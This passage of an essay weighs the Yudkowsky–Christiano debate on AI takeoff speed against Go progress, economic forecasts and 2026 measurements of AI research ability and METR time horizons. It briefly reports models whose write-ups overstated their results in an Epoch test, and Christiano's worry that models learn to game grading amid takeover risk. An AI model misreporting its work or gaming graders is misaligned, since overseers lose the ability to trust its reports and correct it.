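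Yudkowsky didn't accept that a design with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He said that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier, and that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Bitcoin is a weaker example than it looks, because it was nearly worthless when it began, as Christiano would expect of a first version. The chimpanzee example is stronger, and Christiano called it the best argument on the other side. He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every version useful. That explains why there was no market for slightly worse humans, but it doesn't settle whether a slightly worse AGI would be nearly as capable.

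### Go and the problem of hindsight

Go was the closest thing Yudkowsky and Christiano had to a test case within AI. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky considered this a break in the trend. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the break and tried to estimate its size.

Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength from results. DeepMind put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the extra computing power it used while playing, and some more because programs that train against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. His estimate started at about five years, rose to seven to nine, and ended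 at a best guess of probably ten. Ten years is just enough to report by AI Impacts' standard.

Christiano attributed the sudden progress in Go to how little anyone had invested in it before. Zen, a leading earlier program, was mostly the work of one programmer, while DeepMind brought a large team. Chess had attracted far more effort, and it improved so steadily that being four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. The contrast supports Christiano, but two games can't establish a general rule. He also conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion of AI research in total to $1 trillion in a single year, and investment can rise suddenly even in a field that is already a large industry.

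Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had searched the past for a measure that made Go look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. This is a good defense of the measure, but a weaker one of the explanation, "too little investment", which is easy to give once a jump has happened. Christiano accepted that he shouldn't get much credit for accounting for Go afterwards.

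He also liked to make forecasts about money, partly to avoid later arguments over whether people had really been trying, and he gave Zen's lone programmer as an example. Trends can also be disputed in hindsight, as the commenter who rejected Sempere's whole exercise complained. If nobody recorded a trend at the time, drawing it later does not show that the event was predictable.

World output avoids this problem because economists already track it. Christiano predicted that it would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This allows faster growth than it seems to. An example in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can simply replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as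 much, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, so with a little growth in human output the total had already doubled, and Christiano's prediction just about holds. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the prediction would fail, because the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as humans, and total output would have grown little in the previous four years.

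When Christiano made the prediction, he gave it a 30% chance of failing, and he later raised that to 40–50%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep world output close to its usual path until an AGI could bypass them.

The two came closest to addressing the same question when they discussed how long an AI would need to improve itself, without human help, until it was overwhelmingly powerful. They agreed that an AI able to do this in two hours would come after one that needed two years. But the slower one matters only if it gets a long enough head start. Christiano roughly guessed that the time needed halves every year. At that rate, the time would fall from two years to two hours in about 13 years, and slower systems would have transformed the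 world long before then.

Yudkowsky thought that AI below some threshold would never get there on its own, however long it ran. As Cotra reads them, he and Christiano both expected the time needed to drop from infinity to a finite number, but disagreed about whether that first number would be large or small. This is another zero-to-one transition, because the rate of unaided self-improvement starts at zero. The first positive rate would have to come from measurements of AI doing AI research, because the history of bridges, ships and Go programs does not contain it.

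## Whether AI in 2026 is already on a trend that leads to AGI

In the 2021 debate, Christiano proposed measuring how well AI makes further AI progress without human input, which would give AGI a past trend of its own. He expected the results to improve continuously. Yudkowsky doubted that a number would capture what matters. He asked how Christiano would have measured the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the result would have reflected the change in quality many people said they felt. Neither had data to support his view. By late 2026, several organisations were measuring something close to what Christiano proposed, though people usually still did part of the work.

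### AI that does AI research

The research group Epoch AI ran the test that comes closest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

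If 2% and 15% count as early measurements of unaided self-improvement, they are small, as Christiano expected. But Epoch's staff chose the problem and built the test. A single gain also doesn't show that the improved model would find the next one, just as new neutrons in a pile of uranium don't show that the pile can sustain a chain reaction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model. The overall rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they delegated harder tasks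 as they came to trust the agents, the agents improved more than the figures suggest.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked some of them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

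AI can speed up research long before it can do the whole job. METR also examined how much AI was accelerating work inside Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports that it found a speedup of possibly a factor of two. Outsiders can't check this figure properly, because most of the evidence METR found most informative is redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic made these redactions and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the figure is right, it describes people and AI working together, so it is at best a precursor to Christiano's measure.

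### The time-horizon trend

None of these research measures has a long history yet. The best-known AI trend with a long one is METR's series of time horizons. To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months would mean doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the reported rate, but the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

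So far, METR's time-horizon series has no jump large enough for AI Impacts to report. One of the fastest recent steps surprised Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that METR estimated about twelve hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. If the doubling time was seven months, AI Impacts' formula puts the successor only about half a year ahead of trend. METR's range for it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even 66 hours would have been only about two years ahead.

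In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought software forecasts like this one were much too conservative. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although the tasks have changed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about four months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

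Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. A model improving at a constant pace could pass through the easier range quickly and appear to jump in ability.

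The most serious doubt is whether the benchmark tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At a stricter success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 41 times Google's real horizon and 33 times OpenAI's, which was about 12 minutes by Naam's figures.

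A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its performance on benchmarks, it would stay about 18 months behind, which would delay AGI without changing much else. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, so the delay may be increasing. He discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could succeed on more than 80% of them.

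Naam has a good explanation for the gap: benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them. Developers can also train models most easily on such tasks. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he trusted a trend more once there was a benchmark for it, partly because people would aim at the benchmark. On that view, the time-horizon trend could continue for years without showing whether AI is getting closer to general intelligence.

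### Smooth progress can be fast

Suppose the trend is sound. At one doubling every 3.6 months, ten years contain about 33 doublings, so to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold a single advance would have to multiply the horizon by

2^(120 / 3.6) ≈ 2^33.3 ≈ 10 billion.

For a technology that doubles every two years, the same threshold is a 32-fold increase. The table shows how large some leaps from METR's 27 hours would be, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

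| New time horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Size in years if it came at once |
|---|---|---|
| One person working for a year | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| One person's 40-year career | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| A thousand people working for ten years | 19.5 | 5.8 |
| 146 million years of one person's work | 33.3 | 10 |

AI could go overnight from tasks of 27 hours to projects that would occupy a thousand people for a decade, and AI Impacts would not list this as a ten-year jump, so the absence of such a jump in AI is weak reassurance. The last column also gives the number of years the same progress would take if the trend continued, so even without a jump, AI would reach year-long tasks in late 2028. Any further speed-up from AI doing AI research would make that date earlier, and AGI could then arrive within months of systems that were clearly short of it.

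Nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to AGI, so the graph fails one of Yudkowsky's conditions for trusting a trend.

Usefulness can also change more sharply than ability. In a 2025 online discussion, one commenter described work where mistakes are costly and somebody has to check the results. As a model improves, the cost of this work falls towards the cost of human checking and stays there until the model is reliable enough to need no checking. Then the remaining cost disappears almost at once. Yudkowsky had made the related point that self-driving cars that handle 99% of road situations are worth almost nothing economically. A smooth rise in reliability could therefore bring disappointing results for a long time and then a sudden loss of jobs.

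Christiano's own views show that gradual progress offers little comfort, because the danger he describes does not require a sudden jump in capabilities. In November 2026, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

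### Whether language models are the right trend

All of these measurements are of large language models and agents built from them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that AGI will come from a different kind of system. He thinks the human brain relies on a fairly simple, undiscovered learning algorithm, and that language models will not scale up to superintelligence without it. Once somebody finds the algorithm, a small team with modest computing power might get from an unimpressive program to a superintelligent one very quickly. If he is right, even a smooth and accurate trend in language models would be a poor guide to AGI, just as the speed of ocean liners was a poor guide to the speed of aeroplanes.

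Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him. He complained that they agree, when asked directly, that AI methods might change in an important way, but then answer every other question as if they couldn't. Whether methods will change in this way is the modern form of Shah's question about whether AGI is a new kind of thing, and a longer record of time horizons can't settle it.

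Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the extreme version had about a 3% chance of happening. In that version, a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips takes its AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He also estimated the chance of a sudden change of method or burst of algorithmic progress worth at least two years of AI progress. He put it at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and about 20% at any point before vastly superhuman AI. He thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility.

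Two years of progress is a fifth of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but at the current doubling rate it would multiply the time horizon by about 100, taking METR's 27 hours to well over a working year. Greenblatt's 10% is therefore a sizeable chance of an advance that would feel like a jump to everyone involved.

He also thought that if AGI comes before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that it will basically have come from scaling up language models, though he said he hadn't considered this figure very carefully. His expectation of gradual progress, he said, didn't depend much on that estimate. Even with a new method, he expected poor versions to come before good ones and large amounts of computing power to matter. This is a better reply to Byrnes than extending the language-model curve, because it could hold even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm. But it rests on the general history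 of technology, which Bensinger thought was nearly irrelevant.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject both sides' assumption that AGI will be a distinct milestone. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects, and that people may never agree on which system was the first AGI. Anyone who saw a nuclear explosion could recognise it, but a company's announcement of AGI would be only a claim that its system meets some definition. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that large economic effects will depend on other inventions and on organisations changing how they work, which takes decades.

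If they are right, there is no zero-to-one transition, and looking for a trend that leads to one is misguided. The uneven results of 2026 support them, since the same generation of models can do a day's programming but fail to design a single useful test of AI. Their point about slow adoption is weaker inside an AI company, though, because the developer is also the customer and can immediately use a new model to help build its successor. A threshold can also matter without anyone recognising it at the time, just as the chain reaction in a uranium pile becomes self-sustaining at a certain point whether or not anyone marks it.

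### How the predictions of 2021 have done

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on bets, but both estimated the chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Christiano gave a one in three chance that AI would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 40% to 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world, and expected AI to have produced little economic growth by then.

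In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude solved a major maths problem. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits Claude with the solution. World output has been growing by around 3% a year, so the proof came while growth was well below 7%.

By Bayes' rule, the odds shift towards Yudkowsky by his probability divided by Christiano's:

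0.40 / 0.33 ≈ 1.2, and 0.65 / 0.33 ≈ 2.

Someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky a 55% to 66% chance of being right. That is a modest change for such a spectacular result, because Christiano had never called the result so unlikely that it would count strongly against his view.

Even this range is too generous to Yudkowsky, because his question, unlike Christiano's, also included a proof that came after growth had passed 7%. His probability for Christiano's question must therefore be the same or lower. Christiano had also been talking about an automated proof, and a strict judge might say that hasn't happened yet because the mathematician took part. A gradualist would also expect an intermediate stage like this, in which people and AI solve a problem together.

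One sign that Yudkowsky had said would count in Christiano's favour was an investment of more than $50 billion in a single model. Whether that has happened depends on what counts as investment in a model. Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press, but that money is for a whole company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that training most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the computing for each of those models cost at most about $140 million, less than a three-hundredth of Yudkowsky's figure. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data, but these would have to add almost $50 billion to reach his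 figure.

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in ability. This supports Yudkowsky a little, since he and Bensinger stressed ideas over spending. But the gains came through a series of models rather than from one secret algorithm.

Industry-wide investment favours Christiano more clearly. Greenblatt pointed out in 2025 that Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have much economic effect before AGI, while gradualists had predicted massive investment. He thought the investment already visible by then should shift the odds by about two to one towards a slower takeoff. If that figure is roughly right, it would cancel the most Yudkowsky could gain from the Riemann hypothesis. The two adjustments compare slightly different pairs of views, so multiplying them gives only a rough result.

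World output could still provide a much stronger test. Christiano expected output to double over four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Suppose the first one-year doubling began at the start of 2029. If output grew by about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 for his prediction to hold. If AGI comes as soon as he now fears it might, his economic forecast could easily fail, even if every measure of AI ability follows a smooth curve.
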